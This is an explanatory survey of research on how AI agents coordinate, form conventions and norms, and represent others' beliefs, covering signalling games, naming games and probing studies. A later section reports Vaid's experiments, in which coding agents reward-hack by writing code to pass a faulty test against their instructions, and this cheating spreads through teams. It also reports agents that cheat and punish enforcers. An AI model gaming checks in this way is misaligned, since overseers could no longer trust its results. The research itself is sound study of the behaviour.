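Hayler and colleagues tested Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, each playing with itself, in nine small environments, including Cat and Dog. The others include repeated signalling games, a card-signalling game called Tiny Hanabi, and a bridge that collapses if both players stay on it too long. The models often failed in seven of the nine. One exception was a narrow tunnel much like Ann and Bob's, where Grok always got both players through in reasonable time and GPT-5.2 failed in 2% of games.

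The researchers also had models write programs to play both roles. In Cat and Dog, these programs averaged 9.75 with their own partner but −0.51 with programs by other models. Some paired the cat with "on" because they took the options in the order "cat, dog" and "on, off". Others paired the cat with "off" because they treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1. Alphabetical order wouldn't resolve the ambiguity either, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

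In one version of Tiny Hanabi, programs coordinated well by matching signals to cards in order. The players could score 10 with a shared code or 8 with a safe option. Ann's signals were A and C, and her cards were 1 and 2. Most programs used A for 1 and C for 2, and programs written by different models averaged 9.53 when paired. Traditional methods for zero-shot coordination ignore such labels and take the safe 8. In the original version, the payoffs favour the reverse code, A for 2 and C for 1. Some programs used that code while others kept to alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48.

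The models did best when a signal had a meaning that the partner could work out. In the Hint–Guess game, Ann shows one of her own cards to tell Bob which of his cards is the target. Suppose Bob holds a red 1 and a blue 2, the target is the blue 2, and Ann holds a red 1 and a green 3. She should show the green 3, although it has nothing in common with the target. Bob can then rule out his red 1, because Ann would have shown her own red 1 if that were the target. Four models from different companies, playing directly rather than through programs, won every game of this kind. They won 92% of games that combined this reasoning with judging which cards were most similar.

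### A shared text of principles

Developers may agree on a general method beforehand, so Hayler and colleagues suggest that they could all give their models the same short text, a "coordination-friendly definition". Their handwritten version tells a model to avoid any action that depends on a signalling code that could be replaced by an equivalent one, or on a division of roles that the players could swap. With this text in the prompt, all 16 pairings of four models scored exactly 5 in every game of Cat and Dog. Showing the models examples of good play from three other games worked much less well.

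When each model was paired with itself, the text reduced failures in six of the nine environments for Grok and in five for GPT-5.2. It also made the models too cautious. In a ten-round version of Cat and Dog, players can try out a code, see whether it works and keep using it. Without the text, Grok averaged 95.8 and GPT-5.2 82.7. With it, both took the safe option every round and scored 50. Grok's failures on the collapsing bridge rose from 14% to 30% because each player waited for the other to go first. A rule against arbitrary roles doesn't help when players have to take different roles and can only assign them arbitrarily.

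The text also lowered the programs' scores in the version of Tiny Hanabi where alphabetical order had worked. Their average with programs by other models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe score of 8. Hayler and colleagues argue that too much caution is still better than relying on brittle conventions. That is true of Cat and Dog but not of these other games, so a good set of principles would also have to specify when a model can trust a convention.

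The researchers then had a language model propose and revise such texts, and kept those that worked best in two of the games. The winning text is about a third as long as the handwritten one. It tells a model to prefer actions that are reasonable under several interpretations a partner might have. It improved Grok's results more than the handwritten text did, but neither raised scores in a small version of Hanabi.

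### Focal points in Amsterdam and Nottingham

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the multiple-choice questions from Bardsley and colleagues' experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with the same instructions to pick, guess or coordinate. They asked each model every question 90 times, with the options in three different orders. The table gives the normalised coordination index under the "coordinate" instruction. Random choice scores roughly 1 on this index. The last two columns show results for a version of the prompt that mentioned local culture.

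| Questions from | People | Llama | Qwen | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

Models from the same family coordinated about as well as people, or better. When Aharon and colleagues pooled the answers of seven Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss models, the models remained competitive with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones.

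One Nottingham question has five options: Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People trying to coordinate mostly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two answers. The culture prompt told each model that it was from Nottingham, that its partner was a person from there too, and that it should choose what they would both like. With this prompt, the models chose Saturday night almost every time.

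The culture prompt improved the results overall, but it also changed the partner from another language model, as in the ordinary prompt, to a local person. The experiment therefore can't show whether the models benefited from thinking about culture or from imagining a human partner.

Models can also agree with each other without agreeing with people. When the options were Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida. The models tended to choose whichever option came first, which doesn't help players coordinate if they see the list in different orders. When a prompt recommended the most distinctive option, nearly all of the models chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. This raised their index to 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but a model choosing Ontario would still fail to match a person choosing Florida.

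Aharon and colleagues measured this problem by mixing answers from people and GPT-oss-120B. In Amsterdam, the mixed group's index was 0.54 lower than that of people alone, and in Nottingham it was 0.87 lower. With the culture prompt, the differences shrank to 0.09 and 0.49.

More reasoning didn't reliably help here either. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option anyway. With the culture prompt, it sometimes chose 1978 over 2000 because Nottingham Forest won the football league that year. People trying to coordinate mostly chose 2000, though a local football fan might also have thought of the 1978 win.

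The models also did well when the players' interests partly conflicted. In the Bargaining Table, two players separately decide which of them should get each of several disks. If they agree, that player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. Pairs of people scored a combined 51.5 on average. When Aharon and colleagues replaced one person's choices with a language model's, the total rose to 60.8. A simple rule that gives each disk to the nearer player scored 65.6, so the language model could have done this well without modeling its partner in detail.

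### Matching and differing

Sometimes agents do better by making different choices. Ballestero and colleagues give the example of two firms that use AI to screen job applicants, half of whom are highly productive. CVs and reference letters are equally informative, but each contains its own random errors. The share of highly productive people among those hired is 69% if both firms' systems read the same source, and 73% if one reads CVs and the other reads letters, because the two firms then no longer make the same mistakes. Coordinated divergence means choosing differently on purpose, and algorithmic monoculture is the tendency of AI systems to make the same choices.

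Ballestero and colleagues gave 16 models, all from 2025 or earlier, the same three tasks as their human participants, with open questions such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

| Players | Any answer | Matching pays | Differing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
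| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Much of the models' success at matching came from their similarity, since two copies gave the same answer 58% of the time without trying to match. But the models also adjusted to the task. When asked to name a positive number, they answered 1 only 5.8% of the time when any answer would do, compared with 78.8% when they were trying to match. The matching prompt also included an instruction to think thoroughly, which the ordinary prompt didn't. When the researchers added this instruction to the ordinary prompt, agreement between copies fell from 57% to 45% among the models still available. Trying to match therefore probably raised agreement by more than the 14 points in the table.

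Similar players find it harder to give different answers. A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt will match its copy every time. Choosing at random makes a match less likely. If two players each choose evenly among *n* options, they match with probability 1/*n*, which is about 8% for the months of the year. But the models often reasoned that they should pick something obscure, and a copy that reasons the same way may pick the same obscure answer.

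The models were capable of differing more often. When Ballestero and colleagues had them list up to 100 valid answers and then choose one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12%. Raising the temperature also helped models to differ, but made them worse at matching. Even at the highest settings, models were still worse than people at differing and better at matching.

Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made little difference to its choices. Agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points when models were rewarded for matching and fell by 2.0 when they were rewarded for differing. Their written reasoning mentioned copies much more often and, when differing was rewarded, mentioned randomising somewhat more often. An agent that used a self-model well would have changed its behaviour more, since randomising is the obvious way to avoid making the same choice as a copy.

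### Why the studies seem to disagree

Hayler and colleagues report that language models coordinate badly, while the other two studies find that they coordinate as well as people or better. The results differ mostly because the studies used different games.

In the focal-point questions, some options stand out because of what they mean, but nothing about a light being on suggests a cat. Hayler and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since their models did well when the labels had an obvious order or when a partner could work out the reason for a hint.

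Models also coordinated better with copies of themselves than with different models, matching 72% of the time rather than 52%. In Cat and Dog, Gemini could coordinate with itself but not with GPT-5.2. A test that pairs a model with itself will therefore tend to overestimate how well it coordinates with other models.

Cat and Dog also has a safe option, removing the wall, which is worth 5. A player trying to name the same city as a partner loses nothing by guessing, so 72% agreement is an excellent result. In Cat and Dog, a signal that the partner read correctly 72% of the time would be worth only 4.4. The studies also use different standards of comparison. Hayler and colleagues compare the models in Cat and Dog with the best safe strategy, whereas the focal-point studies compare them with people, who often fail to match.

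The safe option may also explain why telling models that their partner was a copy changed their play so much in one study and so little in the other. In Cat and Dog, it encouraged them to give up a certain 5 points, but the naming task had no safe option.

The games also differ in how much they reveal about theory of mind. Two similar models can match on "name a city" without thinking about each other, but to play Cat and Dog well, Ann has to consider how Bob will interpret the light and recognise that she doesn't know. The models' failures at Cat and Dog are therefore better evidence about their grasp of a partner's beliefs than their successes at naming cities, though Hayler and colleagues point out that a model may also fail because it didn't notice that no convention existed.

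### Recognising a partner's strategy in Overcooked

When a game has many moves, an agent can watch its partner and adapt. Ni and colleagues developed a method for this in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks put onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it. Their agents learned through reinforcement learning and weren't language models.

Earlier methods trained one agent with a varied pool of partners. Ni and colleagues argue that such an agent tends to learn a compromise that works tolerably with everyone, without adapting to anyone. They instead trained several specialists:

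1. They trained a pool of ten pairs with different rewards, so that the pairs learned different ways of working.
2. They grouped the pairs by how well they played together. The similarity of two pairs is their total score when they swap partners, divided by their total score with their own partners. If each pair scores 200 on its own and the two swapped pairs score 120 and 80, the similarity is 200/400 = 0.5.
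3. They trained one specialist to play well with each group.
4. They trained a network for each group to predict its members' intentions, such as picking up an onion or delivering a dish, and a general network to do the same for all groups.

In a new game, the agent starts with a random specialist. The general network adjusts its predictions to what the partner has done so far. The agent compares these predictions with those of each group's network, then switches to the specialist for the group whose predictions are closest.

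Ni and colleagues tested the method in seven kitchens with unfamiliar partners. The method matched or beat a single all-purpose agent in six kitchens when players could see the whole kitchen, and in all seven when they could see only part of it. In one difficult kitchen, the researchers varied the size of the pool from 5 to 75 partners. Both kinds of agent improved with more partners, but the adaptive one improved more.

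The partners were all programs trained with the same learning algorithm, so the method may work less well with people, who can change strategy or make unusual mistakes. A version that predicted only individual actions, such as "move left", did almost as well as the one that predicted intentions. Most of the benefit seems to come from recognising what kind of partner the agent has, which doesn't require theory of mind.

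## Experiments on populations: how conventions and norms form among AI agents

A cook in Overcooked can watch one partner for a whole game. In a large population, an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice, yet everyone can still end up following one convention. In the 1990s, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied how artificial agents can coordinate through social laws, which a designer writes in advance, and through conventions that emerge as the agents interact. A designer who controls every robot in a warehouse can make them all keep right, but nobody controls all the robotaxis from three companies, so their conventions would have to emerge.

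### The naming game

The standard model of an emerging convention is the naming game, in which a population has to agree on a name for something. Each agent has an inventory of names, which is empty at the start. De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, describe the basic algorithm, which repeats three steps:

1. Pick two agents at random, one as speaker and the other as listener.
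2. The speaker says a name chosen at random from its inventory, or invents one if the inventory is empty.
3. If the listener already has this name, both agents delete all their other names. If not, the listener adds it.

Here is one possible run, in which four agents need a name for a new tool. The last four columns show their inventories after each round.

| Round | Speaker and listener | Name | Ann | Bob | Carol | Dan |
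|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann to Bob | lume (new) | lume | lume | – | – |
| 2 | Carol to Dan | tak (new) | lume | lume | tak | tak |
| 3 | Bob to Carol | lume | lume | lume | tak, lume | tak |
| 4 | Dan to Ann | tak | lume, tak | lume | tak, lume | tak |
| 5 | Carol to Bob | lume | lume, tak | lume | lume | tak |
| 6 | Ann to Dan | lume | lume, tak | lume | lume | tak, lume |
| 7 | Bob to Dan | lume | lume, tak | lume | lume | lume |
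| 8 | Carol to Ann | lume | lume | lume | lume | lume |

Chance decided which word won. If Carol had said "tak" in round 5, Bob would have added it, and "tak" would have been in four inventories and "lume" in three. The agents never forecast what a listener knows, so a population can reach a shared convention without opponent models. If any two agents can meet, the number of conversations needed grows roughly as *N*^(3/2), where *N* is the number of agents. So four times as many agents need about eight times as many conversations.

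The agents can reach agreement even if they don't follow the algorithm reliably. De Nobili and colleagues had a language model decide, in step 3, whether to accept the name the speaker proposed. At its most random setting, Phi-3 failed to accept about 70% of the names already in its inventory, but the population still reached agreement.

### Populations of language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) let language models make the choices themselves. In their main experiment, 24 copies of one model chose from ten letters. A program paired copies at random, and each gained 100 points if they chose the same letter or lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt showed each copy its own last five interactions and described a game with a single partner, without mentioning a population.

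All four models reached consensus, three of them within 15 population rounds. Populations of 200 also agreed on a letter, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters. The latter always settled on A, which individual copies strongly preferred from the start. But when the choices were ten letters without A, some letters still won much more often than others, even in models whose first choices showed no significant preference.

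To find out why, they studied Llama 3.1 choosing between Q and M. Its first choice was M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with having no preference. After one interaction, it nearly always kept its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched if it hadn't. The bias appeared in the third choice. After an agent chose M while its partner chose Q, and then Q while its partner chose M, it chose M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped in this history, a model that treated them alike would choose Q 85% of the time, but Llama 3.1 chose Q only 45% of the time. Across the eight most likely histories, it chose M 56% of the time. Agents were then more likely to meet others using M, which reinforced the bias.

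Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias because copies tested without a history don't show it. But a single copy does show it when given the right history, so the bias seems to come from how each copy responds to past interactions, which the population supplies.

A minority can overturn an established convention. The experiment began with populations that had only ever used one letter. "Committed" agents that always chose the other letter then joined them. In an earlier experiment with people, the rest of the group switched once about 25% of its members were committed. For language models, the threshold depended on the model and on which letter was established. It was as low as 2% for Llama 3, or one agent in a population of 48, and as high as 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

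### Did the models already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the models may just be reproducing descriptions of such experiments from their training data. They showed 14 models the rules and asked each one ten times whether it recognised the game, what to do after a match and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and said that a player should repeat a successful choice, and many predicted that the players would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that the simulation code makes agreement more likely by deleting a player's other names after a match.

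*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery et al., 2025) points out that every model asked about the game answered that it was playing against one partner. If each pair stuck to its first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters, and the population would never agree. The same objection applies to a strategy of deleting names after a match. A memorised script would also not explain why small minorities can overturn a convention, or why different models favour different letters.

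The choices between Q and M support the reply. If agents always kept their letter after a match and took their partner's after a mismatch, mismatched pairs would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would never change. Consensus must therefore depend on how the models respond to longer histories, which "repeat what worked" doesn't specify.

Barrie and Törnberg's objection still limits what the experiment shows about individual agents. A model may repeat a successful choice because its training data described this as the right move, and its choices would look the same if it had worked this out independently.

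### Large groups and fixed outcomes

An agent that chooses between two words and remembers up to five interactions can have only 1,365 different memories. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) measured how likely a model was to choose each word after each of these memories. They then simulated agents that chose with these probabilities, which let them study populations far too large to run with real models.

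They tested four models on eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", and found that interaction could strengthen or reverse a model's initial preference, or create a preference where the model had none. Llama, for example, initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more agents usually settled on "gay". Models with nearly identical initial preferences could also end up favouring different words. Given "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi populations favoured "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations favoured "his".

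As populations grew, one word won more often. Above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. This threshold ranged from two agents (Llama with "short" and "tall") to around 10,000 (Qwen with "Black" and "White").

Luck averages out in large groups. Suppose each agent's first choice is equally likely to be either word. Among 24 agents, the share choosing a particular word typically differs from one half by about 10 percentage points, which may be enough to lead the group to settle on the weaker word. Among 10,000 agents, it typically differs by only half a point, so the stronger word's small advantage decides the outcome. In some cases, a large population that already used the weaker word would keep it, but large populations that start without a convention never reach it. Either convention may therefore emerge in a test with 24 agents, even if a larger deployment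 would always produce the same one.

### Networks and memory

In most real systems, each agent interacts with only some of the others. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, placed 1,000 to 100,000 of the same simulated agents on different networks. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on the sparsest network, but the winning word rarely changed. In one exception, 10,000 simulated GPT-4o agents always chose "she" over "he" when any two could meet, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had four fixed neighbours.

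The network had a larger effect on how easily a minority could overturn a convention. In a network where a few hubs had many connections, the median threshold was 3% when the committed agents occupied the hubs, 16% when they were placed at random, and 35% when they had the fewest connections. For most of the models, conventions were easier to overturn on a network than when every agent could meet every other. Earlier tests without a network may therefore have made these populations look more stable than they would be in practice.

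A longer memory can make agreement harder. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran 432 naming games with 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash, each connected to three others. In networks without tight clusters, pairs matched 99.6% of the time by the end if agents remembered two interactions, but 85.2% if they remembered ten. Networks with tight clusters kept more letters in use because different neighbourhoods settled on different letters. When agents remembered ten interactions, these networks settled about three times as fast as the others but were further from overall agreement.

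Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple rules. Under fictitious play, an agent chooses the letter its partners have chosen most often. Under reward learning, it repeats the letter that has earned it the most points on average. Suppose an agent chose P four times while its partners chose P, J, J and P, then chose Q while its partner chose J. Under reward learning, the agent would choose P next, because P earned an average of 25 points, more than any other letter. Under fictitious play, it would choose J, because three of its five partners did.

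Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length. The agents behaved as if they had an opponent model, though counting partners' past choices requires no theory of mind. Asking them in the prompt which letter was most likely to succeed, given the history, may have encouraged this behaviour.

### Learning norms from punishment

Unlike the conventions in these games, a norm may need punishment to keep it going, so agents have to learn which actions to punish.

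In 2022, Raphael Köster and colleagues studied reinforcement-learning agents that gathered berries, one kind of which was poisonous. The poison acted slowly, so the agents found it hard to learn which berries harmed them. They learned to avoid the poisonous berries more easily when other agents punished those who ate them. Adding a ban on a harmless kind of berry improved the results further, perhaps because it gave agents more practice at enforcing and obeying rules. The earlier *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) reports a similar effect.

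Köster's team wrote the rules themselves, whereas the agents in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) have to learn which behaviour their group punishes. One of the games has red, green and blue berries, and each colour grows faster the more of it there is. Everyone therefore benefits if the group plants a single colour, but half the agents prefer red and half prefer green. Planting takes time that an agent could spend eating. An agent's colour shows what it last planted, or turns grey if it has been eating instead. Agents can "zap" each other, and an agent zapped twice in quick succession is penalised.

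Each agent sees a record of every time one agent zapped another or had the chance and didn't. From this record, it trains a classifier to estimate the probability Ψ that the group would punish the behaviour it is looking at. When it zaps someone, it then receives an extra reward of

- +α if Ψ is at least 0.5, and
- −β if Ψ is below 0.5.

Early in training, the agents zap each other more or less at random, and by chance some colours attract slightly more punishment. The classifiers learn this pattern. The extra reward leads agents to punish in line with it, which makes the pattern stronger and easier to learn. Groups of these agents moved closer to a single colour and collected more reward than ordinary learners. They zapped each other about as often, so the improvement must have come from whom they punished. Some groups settled on blue, which nobody preferred.

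The classifier models the group's disapproval, so it resembles Bicchieri's normative expectation, a belief about what others think one should do. But it predicts what others will punish without representing what any of them believes. The designers also built in the motive to punish as the group does, so the experiment can't explain where this motive comes from. The classifier worked well only if the researchers stopped training it partway through. Otherwise the gains soon faded, possibly because the classifier lost the ability to recognise violations once they had become rare.

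Researchers have also let language models punish each other. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) describes a study by Vallinder and Hughes in which twelve copies of a model could give resources to each other. The better-performing half survived each game, and new copies wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among copies of GPT-4o. When agents could also give up resources to punish others, Claude did so sparingly and scored somewhat higher, while Gemini 1.5 Flash punished so much that it lost resources. In a study by Horiguchi and colleagues, agents prompted to be bold and vengeful cheated almost universally in two of ten runs, and punished those who tried to punish cheating.

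### Inferring the rules of a group

A newcomer can also learn norms by watching what people avoid, without seeing anyone get punished. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that do this. Each agent starts with a list of possible rules and a low prior probability for each one. Whenever another agent acts, the observer updates its belief in every rule ν:

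P(ν | action) ∝ P(action | ν) × P(ν).

To work out P(action | ν), the observer imagines how an agent that follows the rule would plan. Such an agent chooses action *a* with probability proportional to exp(*Q*(*a*)), where *Q*(*a*) is the value of *a* to that agent. This resembles inferring goals from actions, except that the observer infers a rule that everyone shares.

Suppose Carol joins a group and thinks there is a 5% chance that it has the rule "don't take apples from another agent's land". She sees Bob walk past a neighbour's apple without taking it. Suppose taking the apple is worth 1 to Bob without the rule and −1 with it, and walking past is worth 0. Bob would walk past with probability 1/(1 + exp(1)) = 0.27 without the rule and 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.73 with it. Each time Carol sees someone walk past an apple, the odds in favour of the rule therefore rise by a factor of 2.7. Her probability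 for the rule is 51% after three such observations and over 95% after six. Each time she sees someone take an apple, the odds fall by the same factor.

In the main experiment, a newcomer watched three experienced agents that followed five rules, out of 68 that it considered possible. They shared a world with apple trees and a river that someone had to keep clean. The newcomer learned most of the five rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn from punishment by trial and error need millions. But by the end, only 32% of the rules it had accepted were rules that the others followed. For example, it sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden when more than 55% of the river was dirty, because the others cleaned the river before it got that bad. It also doubted the real rule that farmers must pay cleaners, because farmers had to chase the cleaners to pay them and often failed.

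The method is fast partly because the observer assumes that all the other agents already know the rules, so it doesn't have to infer what each one believes about them. Kleiman-Weiner's Reciprocators use a similar shortcut.

As agents died and new ones replaced them, a rule was more likely to survive the more often newcomers saw others follow it. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to only one role, such as cleaning the river, could disappear even when agents lived for 600 steps, because newcomers saw fewer examples. In another experiment, three agents started without shared rules. They tried out possible rules, watched each other and came to agree on several, many of which served no purpose.

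In these experiments, the designers gave each agent an internal penalty for breaking any rule it believed in. Apart from this, there were no punishments. The experiments therefore show how agents can learn what a rule is, but they don't explain why agents would follow it.

### Three tests for a norm

Vinitsky's agents punish violations, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's don't, and language models might sustain norms through some process unlike either. Anagnou and Salge therefore propose looking for norms in a group's behaviour first and investigating how its members think afterwards. They use three tests:

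1. **Regularity.** Do the members' choices become more alike?
2. **Social maintenance.** If agents lose their means of rewarding and punishing each other, does the regularity disappear? If it doesn't, did the group maintain it socially in the past?
3. **Multiple equilibria.** When the system runs many times under similar conditions, do different groups settle on different behaviour?

The second test rules out regularities that come from the environment, such as animals all drinking at the only water source in a dry landscape. It requires that agents act as if something is at stake for them, and that they can affect both one another and what is at stake for others. The third test rules out social pressure that always leads to the same result. High-speed trading firms, for example, push each other to become faster, but this leads to the same race for speed in every market. Calvano and colleagues'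 pricing algorithms also put pressure on each other, but the prices they settled on varied between runs.

The table applies these criteria to the experiments above. The first two rows follow Anagnou and Salge's own verdicts.

| Case | Regularity? | Socially maintained? | Multiple equilibria? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game, 24 language models | Yes | Yes, since a mismatch costs both players points | Yes, though some names are favoured |
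| Naming game, above the size threshold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vinitsky and colleagues' berry planters | Yes, in many groups | Probably, through zapping | Yes |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents | Yes | Doubtful, since nobody rewards or punishes anyone | Plausible, since many rules were arbitrary |

So the same behaviour can count as a norm in a small population but not in a large one. This is consistent with Anagnou and Salge's definition, but it means we can't tell whether a group has a norm by looking at that group alone.

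The tests also don't separate norms from conventions. The naming game passes as a norm because players lose points when they fail to match, but no player expects the others to disapprove. By Bicchieri's definition it is at most a convention, and Lewis's definition of a convention also requires common knowledge. Anagnou and Salge accept this breadth because they don't want to assume that machines have human-like expectations. Most of the verdicts in the table also come from reading how the games work, but the second test is an intervention. A proper test might, for example, remove the zapping from a settled group and check whether the group kept planting the same colour.

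Anagnou and Salge also point out that researchers in existing experiments usually tell the models what to care about, such as scoring as many points as possible. These experiments therefore reveal little about the norms that models would form without an assigned goal.

### Cheating that spreads

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, used a setting closer to real work to study reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting its flaws. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing special code to pass a test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed each experiment's predictions and analysis in advance.

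Most of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, which cheated 7% of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code and whether each submission was accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The effect varied between models. An accepted cheat in the record raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

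Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated. After one round, 11% of the others cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. The rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

Agents might cheat because they are imitating a teammate, because they believe cheating is approved, or because the team has developed a norm. Several of Vaid's experiments help separate these explanations. The results below are all for GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from different experiments, so small differences between rows may not mean much.

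| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record | 6% |
| No cheat, but a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| A teammate's cheat, with no sign that it was accepted | 64% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 96% |
| A teammate's cheat, accepted but reversed after an audit | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat, rejected by an AI reviewer in nearly every case | 34% |

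Imitation explains much of the cheating. A teammate's cheat raised the cheating rate from 6% to 64%, even without any sign of approval. The agents had a practical reason to copy it, since their own correct code kept failing and the teammate's code passed. This would also explain why a third of them cheated even after a reviewer had rejected the teammate's example.

Agents' beliefs about what is approved explain most of the rest. The statement about acceptance raised cheating to 44% even with no cheat to copy, and changing only the label on a cheat had a large effect. This belief seems to be mainly about the automated check, not about teammates. When the cheater posted a message recommending the cheat, the rate of cheating didn't change. A warning from an honest teammate cut it from 64% to 21%, but the warning also named the faulty test and repeated the rule, so it may have worked as a reminder.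 Once the check had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite the warning.

Vaid concludes that the automated check "provided the group norm". The evidence for a norm is weaker than for the other two explanations. Nobody in these teams rewarded cheats or punished honest agents, so cheating doesn't clearly pass Anagnou and Salge's second test. Cheating also didn't last in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule when they moved on to a second problem. In a separate experiment, agents that went on to another problem within the same conversation cheated 70% of the time if their first problem had shown them an accepted cheat, and 32% if it hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%.

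Copying can spread a behaviour through a group even when nobody enforces it. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* gives the example of female fruit flies, which come to prefer males of a particular colour after watching other females mate with them. These preferences spread and become local traditions, but it is doubtful that the flies have norms. Cheating among Vaid's agents would look more like a norm if agents began to punish teammates who reported the faulty test, just as Horiguchi's agents punished those who punished cheating.

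## Evidence from inside language models: how they represent others' beliefs

Vaid's experiments separated imitation from beliefs about approval by changing what agents saw. But we can't tell from an agent's choices how it reached them. If a model correctly answers that Sally will look for her marble where she left it, it may have worked out what she saw, or it may have matched the story to many similar ones in its training text, where the right answer is usually the first place mentioned.

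Changing the story doesn't settle the question either. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites work in which researchers searched for variants that models find hard. On these, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 9% and Llama 3.1 70B's to 0%. But adults also fail some altered versions, and a model that passed them all might only have learned a more general pattern.

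### Reading activations and changing them

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a long list of numbers, called its activations. Components called attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the activations at the last token determine the next word.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a quantity off the activations. Researchers collect activations *x* from many stories, label each story (for example, by whether Sally believes the marble is in the basket), and choose weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

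P(yes) = 1/(1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*)))

fits the labels. If the probe is accurate on new stories, the activations contain the information, though the model may not use it.

In an intervention, researchers change some of the model's activations and check whether its answer changes. Typically, they run the model on two stories that differ in one respect and copy some activations from one run into the other. If the answer changes as predicted, those activations can affect it. But the copying may put the model into a state it never reaches on its own, so researchers also delete a component during an ordinary run to see whether the answer depends on it.

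### Early probes

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) probed Mistral 7B, a small open model. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in some versions but not in others. The researchers added a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", then trained one probe to predict whether it was true and another to predict whether Noor believed it. Probes on many attention heads could predict whether the statement was true. Probes on most heads could not predict Noor's belief, but those on a few heads in the middle layers did so with over 80% accuracy.

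The researchers then pushed the best heads' activations in the direction that the probes associated with "Noor believes this, but it is false". Mistral's accuracy rose from 33% to 66% on false-belief questions and fell from 95% to 85% on true-belief questions. Pushes in random directions had almost no effect. Mistral also answered both versions of a story correctly more often (58% of the time, up from 31%), so the push did more than make it favour one answer. DeepSeek 7B's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 47% to 74%, but it answered both versions correctly about as often as before (38% of the time, up from 37%), so the push may only have made it favour one answer.

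### Looking up what a character saw

These probes don't show how a model works out what a character believes. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced the steps in Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to answer what Carla believes the cup contains.

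1. In layers 20 to 34, the model marks the characters and objects by order of appearance. Carla is the second character and the cup is the second object.
2. By layers 33 to 38, it has copied these marks to the drinks. The activations at "coffee" now include "second character, second object", along with a mark for "second drink".
3. At the end of the question, the model has the marks for Carla and the cup. An attention step finds the drink with the same pair of marks and retrieves "second drink".
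4. Between layers 52 and 56, another attention step uses "second drink" to retrieve the word "coffee".

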